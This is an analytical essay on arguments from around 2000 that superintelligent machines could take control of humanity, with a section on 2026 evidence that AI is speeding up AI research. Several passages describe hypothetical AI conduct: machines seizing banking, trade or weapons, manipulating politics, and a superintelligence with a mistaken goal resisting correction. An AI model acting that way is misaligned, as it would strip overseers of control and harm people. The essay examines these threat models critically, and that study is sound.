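# Why people feared machines taking control of humanity: the arguments made around 2000

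## What was feared around 2000, and by whom

Between about 1997 and 2009, a small circle of engineers, roboticists, philosophers and critics argued about whether machines smarter than people would end human control of the world. Most of them worked with computers for a living, and several thought such machines were only a few decades away. Those who were worried feared machine supremacy, in which machines rather than people decide what happens to humanity. Some imagined machines taking control by force, while others imagined people handing over decisions too gradually for anyone to notice. Enthusiasts looked forward to merging with the machines, and sceptics thought the forecasts rested on a poor understanding of software.

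The machines people feared went by several names, of which "superintelligence" has lasted best. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in a mailing-list *FAQ*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from dealing with others to doing original science and making wise judgements. The definition leaves open whether it is a computer, a network, a human brain with extra circuitry or something else, and whether it is conscious. Bostrom also reported a distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. A weak superintelligence would be a humanlike mind running faster, for example at a thousand times human speed, while a strong one would also be qualitatively better. He pointed out that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. He allowed that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut.

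Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) did not count Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a superintelligence. Deep Blue was clever only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best players. The paper also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

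Estimates of the brain's computing power made superhuman AI seem near. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections carrying 100 signals a second at 5 bits a signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec, working from the human retina, had put the figure at 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². If processor speed kept doubling every twelve to eighteen months, as Moore's law predicted, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. Bostrom saw a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the new century. These estimates covered only hardware. He expected neuroscience to help supply the software, and sceptics had most to say about that point.

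### Forerunners

The fear was more than a century old. On 13 June 1863 *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed Cellarius. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts Butler's view that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well, at least while they needed people to feed and repair them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he was gloomier, and described machines as living like parasites on human self-interest. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had *Erewhon* in mind when he wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that once machines could think, people should expect them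 to take control at some stage.

Later writers described how machines could take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Science* that if people cannot interrupt a fast machine, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, and stressed how little anyone could foresee beyond it.

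### The speakers and their texts

By the end of the 1990s, different people were making such predictions. Whitby and Oliver (2000), two British critics of the idea, remarked that technologists and commentators writing non-fiction had lately begun to discuss machine domination more often. One of these technologists was Moravec, who had helped to found the robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, the largest in the world. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), he forecast that robots would eventually succeed human beings. Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, described in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) a future in which people achieved near-immortality by merging with robotic technology. Neither man was campaigning against what he foresaw, but their books mattered to opponents as evidence that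 accomplished engineers thought such futures were possible and close.

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published his warning before both of the 1999 books. His *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March 1997, and the next day he summarised its thesis in a *Times Higher* article, *Come in humans, your time is up*. He argued that people rule the earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, that machines will become more intelligent, and that people must then be ready for "a life of slavery". A slightly revised version of the book followed under the title *In the Mind of the Machine*. Andrew (1999) reviewed it and noted the publicity that Warwick's views and robots had attracted in the press and on the BBC. Salon (1999) described him as the futurist British news outlets were most likely to quote. Despite his alarm about intelligent machines,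 he was also putting electronic implants into his own body.

Bill Joy came to the subject through Kurzweil. He was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls sitting in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 while Kurzweil argued that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. The philosopher John Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Searle's reply bears on whether a person could survive as a robot, but not on whether machines could take control, since a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it need not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, Joy then read Moravec's *Robot*, and the resulting essay, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, brought the dispute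 to a wide public. Joy feared three technologies together: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, or GNR. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that society should give up developing technologies that are too dangerous.

Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains, was writing about "species dominance" by 1999 and published a book, *The Artilect War*, in 2005. A 2008 conference paper with the same title condensed the book. By then he was directing a four-year, 3-million-yuan project at Xiamen University in China to build a brain from 15,000 evolved neural-network modules. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who oppose building them, and that their dispute would end in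 a war killing billions. A third group, the Cyborgs, would hope to turn themselves into artilects. De Garis called himself highly ambivalent about building artilects but continued the work.

The best-known sceptic was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had pioneered virtual reality. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he named cybernetic totalism, which culminates in the expectation that computers will soon become "the ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life". He thought people who held these beliefs had confused ideal computers with real ones, whose software improves much more slowly than their hardware. He feared that the ideology itself might do harm on a large scale, even without superintelligence. Blay Whitby, of the computer science and artificial intelligence group at the University of Sussex, and his co-author Kane Oliver gave the prediction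 more credit, concluding that a machine takeover was possible, but neither inevitable nor probable. Whitby was arguing against Warwick in particular. When Warwick came to lecture at Sussex, the University of Sussex (2002) noted in its announcement that Whitby had been "highly critical" of Warwick's methods and claims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bill Hibbard took superintelligence seriously, thought it could be disastrous, and believed the remedy lay in the machine's goals. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a book-length account of Friendly AI, his term for AI designed from the start to have goals that are good for people. Bostrom had moved from the London School of Economics to Yale by the time of *Existential Risks*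 (2002), which surveys ways humanity might perish or permanently lose its potential. Among the sudden endings, it ranks "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough order of probability, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) then called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of such machines.

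Yudkowsky and Bostrom both had ties to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond present human limits. According to Bostrom, many transhumanists wanted to grow into superintelligences themselves. The same person often both feared the machines and was enthusiastic about them, so sorting people into friends and enemies of technology would misclassify many of them.

### Tyranny, reliance and co-evolution

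The speakers did not all fear the same event. Whitby and Oliver separated three ways in which machines might come to dominate people:

- **Tyranny.** Robots exert direct power over people without their consent. Warwick described this outcome, and de Garis seemed to mean something similar.
- **Cultural reliance.** People let a dependency develop because they care more about comfort than about keeping control of their technology. They end by giving up power more or less willingly. Whitby's image for the attraction was a warm electric blanket.
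- **Co-evolution.** People and robots both change, until human dependence or robot usefulness has gone so far that one might speak of domination. In extreme cases people themselves would have altered so much that prediction becomes worthless; milder cases come to look like tyranny or reliance.

Whitby and Oliver also distinguished overtaking from takeover. Machines overtake people when they surpass them in ability, and take over when they come to hold power over people, whether the machines seize it or people give it up. An advanced machine culture might, for example, cut off all contact with humanity, and people would then have been overtaken but would still govern themselves. Whitby and Oliver thought it egotistical to be distressed merely at being outclassed.

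The example shows that machines could surpass humans without taking control of them. It doesn't show how likely a takeover would be once machines had surpassed us, so people could accept the example and still draw opposite conclusions. In de Garis's account, the Terrans hope the artilects will leave the planet in this way, in search of bigger things, but still prepare for the worst.

Citing lack of space, Whitby and Oliver argued in detail only against tyranny. They took the success of that argument as a strong sign that people could also avoid the other two kinds of domination, reliance and co-evolution. They held that any of the three would require many clearly mistaken choices. This is plausible for tyranny, where somebody has to arm the robots, but less plausible for reliance, which could grow out of choices that each looked sensible at the time.

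Some of the fears also do not fit the scheme. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal might destroy humanity without trying to rule it. A few rich or powerful people might use machines to rule everyone else, which would be tyranny by humans rather than by machines.

### Two lists from the time

Two of the participants drew up lists. De Garis listed six arguments he expected the Terrans to make. Hibbard listed nine threats and opportunities that would compete for public attention once people took intelligent machines seriously. All of Hibbard's items contain a threat except universal wealth without work. The numbers in brackets are from their lists.

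| Subject | De Garis's Terran arguments (2008) | Hibbard's threats (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and rule | Preserve the human species (1) | Machines ruling or owning the world, for themselves or for a human elite (4) |
| Human identity | Fear of difference (2) | Challenge to belief in the unique human soul (6) |
| Altered humans | Rejection of the Cyborgs (3) | Augmented people who stay selfish and xenophobic (9) |
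| Unpredictability | Unpredictable complexity (4) | Unpredictable new knowledge (8) |
| Risk imposed on others | Cosmist inconsideration (5) | – |
| Timing | "First strike" time window (6) | – |
| Work and daily life | – | Total unemployment (1); a dependent and idle population (3); addiction to virtual reality (7) |
| War | – | Wars that are politically easy to start (5) |

De Garis was predicting what a future party, the Terrans, would say, rather than simply making his own case against the machines. His sixth entry is about when Terrans should act and adds no reason for opposing artilects. Hibbard opposed a ban and wanted superintelligence built under regulation. Only one of his entries directly concerns machine rule, and there he thought a human elite was more likely to benefit.

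No standard list of reasons against machine rule exists, and combining these two would not produce one. Both leave out machines that copy themselves, which were central to Joy's essay, and machines that well-meaning programmers give the wrong goal, the danger that most concerned Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Seeing the full range of reasons requires reading both the lists and the essays.

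## From smarter machines to machine rule

Most of the reasons for fearing machine supremacy build on the argument that machines will become more intelligent than people and, because intelligence put people in charge of the earth, will then take charge themselves. Warwick argued almost exactly this in 1997, and Joy, de Garis and Hibbard each relied on some version of it. The argument combines a forecast about technology with a claim about where power comes from, and the two need different evidence. Whitby and Oliver, for example, attacked the claim about power without disputing the forecast.

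### The hardware forecast

De Garis gave the boldest figures. He took the brain to have 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to 10⁴ others, for a total of 10¹⁵ connections. At a maximum of about 10 bits a second per connection, the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second. Extrapolating Moore's law, he expected that by about 2020 a handheld device could store one bit on every atom, or a trillion trillion (10²⁴) bits in all. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second), he calculated that the device could process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second. That is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate, which was the basis for his claim that artilects would be trillions of trillions of times above the human level. For an artilect the size of an asteroid, he gave 10⁵² bits a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

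The brain calculation is correct given its inputs, but the device calculation is ten times too high, because 10²⁴ bits switching 10¹⁵ times a second make 10³⁹, not 10⁴⁰. That error hardly matters beside a gap this large. The date is a more serious problem, since 2020 passed without any such device. De Garis wrote in 2008 that the top supercomputers were close to 10¹⁶ bits a second. Reaching 10⁴⁰ from there would take about eighty doublings, or until the late 2080s at one doubling a year.

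Another difficulty is heat. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release for every bit it erases. At room temperature, erasing 10³⁹ bits a second would release at least 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times the power of all the sunlight reaching the earth. De Garis knew about this problem and assumed that engineers would switch to reversible computing, which can in principle avoid this heat because it preserves information instead of erasing it.

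Even with these corrections, the comparison covers only how many signals a system can handle, not what it does with them. A computer running at the same speed can play chess or print invoices, depending on its program, and a device flipping 10³⁹ bits at random would do nothing useful. De Garis admitted that the supercomputers of 2008, which had nearly reached his figure for the brain, were still "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought the missing element was knowledge of how the brain uses its circuits, and he expected neuroscientists with molecular-scale tools to supply it.

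Estimates for the brain were uncertain too. Moravec's and Bostrom's differed by a factor of a thousand, and Kurzweil estimated that the brain had 10¹⁴ connections, a tenth of de Garis's number. But hardware could make up a thousandfold difference in ten doublings, which would take ten to fifteen years at the pace people then assumed. As long as hardware kept improving exponentially, a mistake about the brain could only delay the predicted outcome.

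Joy made a more modest forecast. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. This follows from Moore's law, since doubling every eighteen months for thirty years gives twenty doublings, or just over a millionfold increase. Until 1999 he had thought physical limits would stop the trend around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, changed his mind. He considered a millionfold gain enough for the machines that Moravec and Kurzweil described, so he thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030.

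Joy also had doubts about software. In all his years of designing programs and processors, he had never felt that he was building an intelligent machine, and he had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable without succeeding. Other people with that experience concluded that superintelligence was a fantasy. Joy concluded that the future would probably not work out as well as its enthusiasts imagined, because people overestimate their ability to design things. There is nothing to fear from an intelligent machine if programmers can't build one, but Joy worried that they would manage to build it and fail to make it safe.

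### Machines that design machines

If Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is right, people would only have to build a machine somewhat better than themselves at designing machines. That machine and its successors would then work out how to build something like an artilect.

The argument gives a reason to think that machines could keep improving without people, but it does not settle how fast. Suppose the first such machine needs two years to design its successor. If each later generation needs half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If each generation needs the same two years, progress continues at a steady pace. If good ideas get harder to find faster than the designers get cleverer, each generation takes longer than the last. Only the first case is an explosion in the full sense, but Good's observation that designing machines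 is an intellectual activity is consistent with all three. Better designers would also have to wait for factories to make chips and for experiments to finish.

Vinge argued that nobody can see far beyond the singularity, and Hibbard gave two reasons for this. Complex systems such as the weather magnify small differences, and minds are especially hard to predict because they make predictions themselves. Superintelligent machines might also discover physics that nobody has thought of. Hibbard accepted that this made any discussion of what follows the singularity doubtful, including his own. Anyone who relies on Vinge's point can reasonably fear what comes after the singularity, but cannot also claim to know that machines will be in charge.

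### Lanier and Kurzweil on software

Lanier did not dispute Moore's law. Much like Joy, he thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but he denied that software would keep up. He argued that before computers could design their own successors, somebody would have to write the program that started the process, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could write it.

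One of Lanier's examples came from his own laptop. Around 1990, a program that indexed his files took about an hour. In 2000, on a machine that was faster in every respect, he had to leave it running overnight. This was partly because, with most methods, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the work. A program that compares every item in a list with every other does about four times the work when the list doubles. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Lanier called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends". Large programs fill up with old code, and hurried programmers work around it in ways that make the code harder for the next programmer to change. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

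Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to avoid writing the software by letting it evolve. He answered that more than a decade of research on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that made software better in general. He also suspected a trade-off between the speed and depth of change. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, a program might quickly improve some part of itself but never rewrite the system it runs on. If that holds generally, it is a direct objection to the intelligence explosion, which requires changes that are both fast and deep.

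Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, questioned Kurzweil's exponential curves. Dinosaurs and many other animals of their time grew larger in a kind of arms race, and extrapolating that trend would have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. In 1966 *Time* used real productivity figures to predict that nobody in America would need to work for a living by 2000. Productivity kept rising, but other things changed too, and people still worked. Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing the points that fitted the curve he wanted.

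Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people struggling with today's problem to misjudge the long run. His example was biochemists in 1985, who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and so doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. On the dinosaurs, he argued that cheaper computing, unlike a bigger body, is always an advantage, so the pressure to improve it continues. He accepted that each technology reaches its limits, but said that engineers then move to another, as they had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

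Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. His teams of three or four people did in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. That improvement of perhaps twelve to fifteen times fits a doubling time of six or seven years. But the estimate also supports much of Lanier's case. Over the 29 years from 2001 to 2030, programmers would become about thirty times as productive, while computing power for the same money, which Kurzweil thought was doubling every year, would grow some 500 million times. Those figures don't show that a thirtyfold gain would be enough to program a mind.

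Kurzweil therefore expected the software to come largely from reverse engineering the brain, rather than from programmers alone. He agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware by 2020, with the software following around 2030. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions that process sound, and a speech recogniser using his models could pick out one speaker from background noise. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

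He also answered the complaint about brittleness. He estimated that the genome without its repetitions contains about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, and that a description of the brain's connections would be a million times larger than the genome. The genes therefore cannot specify each connection. They set up processes that start with a lot of randomness and organise themselves through experience. Engineers could do the same with neural networks and other self-organising methods, and so get complex behaviour without writing every rule.

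### Capability in late 2026

By 2026, enough evidence existed to check both men's claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them involving software. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by those times, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

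This counts against Lanier's forecast. Computers write complicated software and are getting better at it much faster than processors ever improved. Part of the gain may come from using more hardware, but Lanier doubted that extra hardware would produce extra ability, and it did. He also argued that when a machine seems intelligent, people may have lowered their own standards to make it look that way, as borrowers do when they take loans they don't need in order to raise the scores that credit-rating software gives them. That is a fair worry about a machine judged by its conversation, but it has much less force for a program judged by whether it passes tests.

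Kurzweil was more accurate about timing than about method. The models of 2026 are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, so he was right that self-organising methods could avoid the brittleness of hand-written rules. But the models' makers did not need a map of the brain's several hundred regions. Lanier was right that programmers would not write intelligence line by line. He had also allowed for "unforeseen intellectual achievements", and learning on this scale can reasonably count as one.

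Machines had still not overtaken people at everything. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and so works best where a computer can check the answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Even so, METR found that models were improving on its hard-to-score tasks.

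The closest thing to a test of the intelligence explosion is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz added that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found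 most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

So the feedback that Good described in 1965 now exists, with people still taking part in it. The doubling of the pace would become an explosion if each gain in speed brought the next one sooner, as when every generation takes half as long as the last, but one estimate of the current pace cannot show that this is happening. The estimate does count against Lanier's suggestion that whatever can change quickly in a computer system cannot change much. In 2000 a sceptic could reasonably reject the argument for machine rule by doubting its forecast about machine intelligence. By late 2026 that had become difficult, and the argument now depends more on the step from intelligence to power.

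### Warwick's inference and Moravec's marsupials

Warwick argued that humans dominate because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. He accepted that machines might never be conscious or think as people do, but he thought they had advantages that brains lack, such as networks that spread decisions over a wide area. He predicted that human intelligence would eventually look "woefully inadequate" beside theirs and that machines would become dominant.

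Even if intelligence explains why people dominate other animals, it does not follow that the most intelligent party always dominates. People also have hands and language, live in large cooperative groups and pass on what they learn. With only one species as evidence, it is hard to separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of these other traits.

One of Warwick's own examples counts against the general law. He thought that if someone were born with a thousand times the normal human brain power, ordinary people could weigh this person down with concrete, drop them in the Thames at night and stop worrying. If so, even a thousandfold advantage in intelligence would not protect someone whose opponents are already in control and act in time.

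Warwick argued that machines differ because people will already have connected them to things that matter. Even a network with no means of affecting the physical world could take over banking, the stock exchange and trade. A network with missiles and pilotless aircraft could do much more. If such a defence system were intelligent, it might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had an intelligent system of its own. The more intelligent system would win, and people would be its pawns. He added that switching the machines off would leave their owners defenceless. His argument here depends on the machines' weapons and people's reliance on them as much as on the machines' intelligence.

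In his review of Warwick's book, Andrew found another weakness. For most of the book, Warwick more or less equates intelligence with the power to dominate. By that definition, more intelligent machines will trivially dominate, but nobody can show that machines will become more intelligent without first showing that they will come to dominate. Results in chess, coding or mathematics would not be enough. Such results are good evidence of intelligence in the ordinary sense, but it would still take an argument to show that this intelligence leads to power.

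In a passage that Joy quoted, Moravec argued that biological species almost never survive meeting superior competitors. His example was South America, which was once an island continent with its own marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two Americas, placental mammals came south. By Moravec's account, they had only slightly more effective metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, yet they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He concluded that superior robots would affect people in the same way in a completely free market.

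Moravec's comparison with the marsupials improves on Warwick's argument because machines would need only a small advantage and would not have to want power. But competition for food and space displaced the marsupials rather than putting them under another animal's rule, so the comparison supports at most a fear of extinction or poverty. The history was also less one-sided than Moravec's summary suggests. Many species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in South America, and one has spread as far north as Canada. More importantly, the marsupials had no say in what the newcomers were like or how the two groups would compete, whereas people design machines and can make rules for them. Moravec himself thought that taxes and laws might protect humanity for a long time.

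### Why the cleverest people do not rule

Whitby and Oliver argued that Warwick was clearly wrong to assert, repeatedly, that intelligence is sufficient to gain power. They pointed out that neither the most intelligent nor the most knowledgeable people rule human societies today or did so in the past, and that other factors matter at least as much. They attributed the mistake to the understandable hubris of academics, who would like intelligence to matter more than it does. They also complained that Warwick cited no factor other than intelligence in support of tyranny. This is unfair to his newspaper article, which also described armed networks.

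Whitby and Oliver have good evidence that being slightly cleverer than other people gives no reliable advantage in politics. If it did, history would look different. But they were comparing people with one another, while Warwick was comparing species. Hibbard's essay explains why the two comparisons can give different results. All humans have roughly the same intelligence compared with what machines may reach. By 2005 computers had already caught up with Kasparov at chess, where he stood out, but the skills he shared with everyone else were still far beyond them. When people are nearly equal in some respect, other things decide who wins, so human politics is weak evidence of what would happen if the differences became enormous.

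Hibbard held that intelligence is "the ultimate source of power in the world". He argued that it explains why people rule the earth instead of some other species, and that power among people depends on intelligent inventions, including weapons, organisation and persuasion. This is a better answer to Whitby and Oliver than Warwick could give. On this view, a king need not be clever to benefit from an army, but his power still comes from the intelligence of the people who invented its weapons and worked out how to organise it.

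Inventors often work for rulers who could not have invented anything, and an intelligent machine might likewise increase the power of whoever owns it. Hibbard explored something like this in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*. If the rich can buy themselves larger brains, and more intelligent people grow richer, then the gaps in both wealth and intelligence will widen. The most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of social decisions. Intelligence would be the source of power, as Hibbard said, but the rulers could still be human.

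He also described one way a machine might turn intelligence into influence. A person can know about 200 others well, but a superintelligent machine might know everyone in the world well and talk to them all at once, and so could predict and manipulate economics and politics. It would not need Warwick's missiles, but it would still need people to listen to it and act on what it told them, and they might not.

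Human history supports a qualified version of Hibbard's view. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and spent most of that time without farms, cities or metal tools, despite having brains about the same size as today's. Intelligence made humans' later power possible, but they first had to accumulate knowledge and learn to cooperate in large numbers. A newly built machine would need some equivalent of both.

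### Perri 6's conditions for a takeover

According to Whitby and Oliver, the British social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname) used these requirements in 1999 to argue against the idea of a takeover. He argued that machines would have to acquire a vast amount of knowledge about the real world, which would take a great deal of time and energy. They would need judgement, which involves analogy and lateral thinking as well as strict analysis. They would also have to act together, which is harder for purely rational agents than for agents with shared cultural values. To gain judgement and the capacity for collective action, they would have to become "machine persons" and full participants in human society. Any power they then won would come by means, and for reasons, that people usually consider legitimate. He called this the central incoherence of the myth of takeover.

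Whitby and Oliver thought this argument was powerful but not a proof, because knowledge that is hard to acquire can still be acquired. They also did not share his conviction that purely rational robots would be incapable of judgement or cooperation.

Perri 6's case has held up better on some of the three requirements than on others. Knowledge is still expensive to acquire, but each machine does not have to acquire it separately. Kurzweil pointed out in 2001 that machines, unlike people, can share what they know instantly, and a company that has trained one model can run many copies of it. Perri 6's case has held up best on judgement, since the models METR tested did worst when they had to decide what was worth measuring or how good an argument was. On collective action, he was probably thinking of separate agents with separate interests. Copies of one program pursuing the same goal would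 have less to disagree about, though they would still have to coordinate and might all make the same mistakes.

Machines could meet all three conditions and still take power illegitimately. A confidence trickster needs good judgement, detailed knowledge of how people behave and often accomplices in order to cheat people, and full participants in a society also stage coups. Perri 6 was right that a machine would have to be able to operate in human society before it could control that society, but he did not show that the machine would have to accept the society's rules. His argument works better against the idea of robots conquering humanity from outside, as a foreign army might, than against the idea of them gaining power from within. His 2001 article, *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I*, concentrates on which socially significant decisions people should delegate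 to machines and who is responsible for the results.

Andrew raised another objection, which applies even to very capable machines. Warwick had contrasted the brain, which has little room to grow, with machine networks that can expand indefinitely. Andrew thought a breakaway group of machines should instead be compared with human brains working together with all the machines that had stayed loyal, which makes a takeover seem less likely. Whether this is reassuring depends partly on how machines improve. If they improve at a steady pace, the loyal ones should stay close to the rebels in ability. In an intelligence explosion, where each improvement speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could become too large to close. The argument also assumes that the loyal machines would stay loyal.

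Warwick's conclusion that more intelligent machines will rule therefore does not follow. It follows only that machines could take control if they were far better than people at skills that win power, such as planning, invention and persuasion, if they had access to weapons, money or willing human helpers, and if no comparable machines opposed them. Whitby and Oliver could accept nearly all of this weaker conclusion, since they never denied that a takeover was possible. It also leaves people with choices the marsupials did not have, about what to connect the machines to and what goals to give them. Whitby and Oliver thought motivation was the most important omission in almost everything written on the subject, because a machine able to dominate humanity might have no reason to do so.

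## Machines whose goals are not ours

Writers around 2000 gave three reasons why a powerful machine might act against people. It might come to despise them. Its goals might be unpredictable because its makers had evolved it instead of designing it. Or it might follow its makers' instructions exactly when those instructions were wrong. De Garis relied on contempt and unpredictability, while Wiener and Bostrom worried about badly chosen instructions. Critics mostly attacked the idea that machines would want to dominate, which was the easiest to dispute.

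### Pests and evolved machines

According to de Garis, the Terrans' major argument was that sufficiently superior artilects might see people as "grossly inferior pests" and decide to wipe them out. He did not explain why superiority would lead to extermination. People do not usually kill animals for being inferior. Farmers poison rats because rats eat their grain, but they leave earthworms alone, though earthworms are much less intelligent. If artilects treated people as pests, it would probably be because people were using something the artilects needed, and people's inferiority would explain only why they lost the conflict.

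The argument from unpredictability is better supported. De Garis thought that a brain with 10¹⁵ connections was too complex for engineers to design by hand, so they would have to evolve artilects with a genetic algorithm. An engineer tests many random designs on a task, creates new ones by combining parts of the best performers and making small random changes, and repeats this until a design does well enough. Nobody has to understand how the final design works. De Garis's Terrans conclude that artilects would behave in ways too complex to predict, which makes them potentially threatening.

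A design might pass the engineer's test for a reason nobody thought of and then behave badly in a situation the test left out. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* listed directed evolution among the approaches that could wipe out humanity, because a system that modifies itself this way does not keep a fixed target. Even a goal that began as harmless could change. But an unpredictable machine might still be harmless. The Terrans would need a reason to think that most of the goals a machine could end up with are bad for people, and de Garis did not give one.

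People can also fail to keep up with machines that they programmed themselves. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs that learned to play draughts by going back over earlier games and adjusting how much weight they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After ten to twenty hours of learning, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried that they would understand it too late, as a driver who reacts slowly may learn of the danger only when the car hits the wall.

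### The wrong instructions

Wiener illustrated the danger of a badly chosen purpose with a bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A more serious example is a machine trained for nuclear war. It could not learn from real experience, since enough experience would probably mean humanity was already gone, so programmers would have to use a war game instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

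Wiener compared such machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. The magic is not malicious. The man asked for money without saying how he was willing to get it, and probably never thought he needed to.

Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2003. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It then turns first the earth and later growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately trivial because the example is meant to show that even a goal unrelated to power or people could lead to this outcome.

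Wiener's owner could have closed the bottle factory if he had noticed the problem in time, but Bostrom's superintelligence would resist any attempt to change its goal, so people might notice the mistake and still be unable to correct it. A reader could fairly ask where this resistance comes from, since nobody programmed the machine to resist.

### The charge of projection

Whitby and Oliver thought that writers who expected machines to seek power might be unknowingly projecting human motives onto them. When these writers discussed motives at all, Warwick said that machines would take over because they knew best, and de Garis instead discussed the motives of the humans who favoured artilects. Whitby and Oliver also pointed out that gaining power over people would take a machine a great deal of effort, and asked why it would bother. They saw no reason to think a robot would acquire the motive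 automatically. Malevolent people might program it in, but Whitby and Oliver considered human malevolence a separate, familiar problem.

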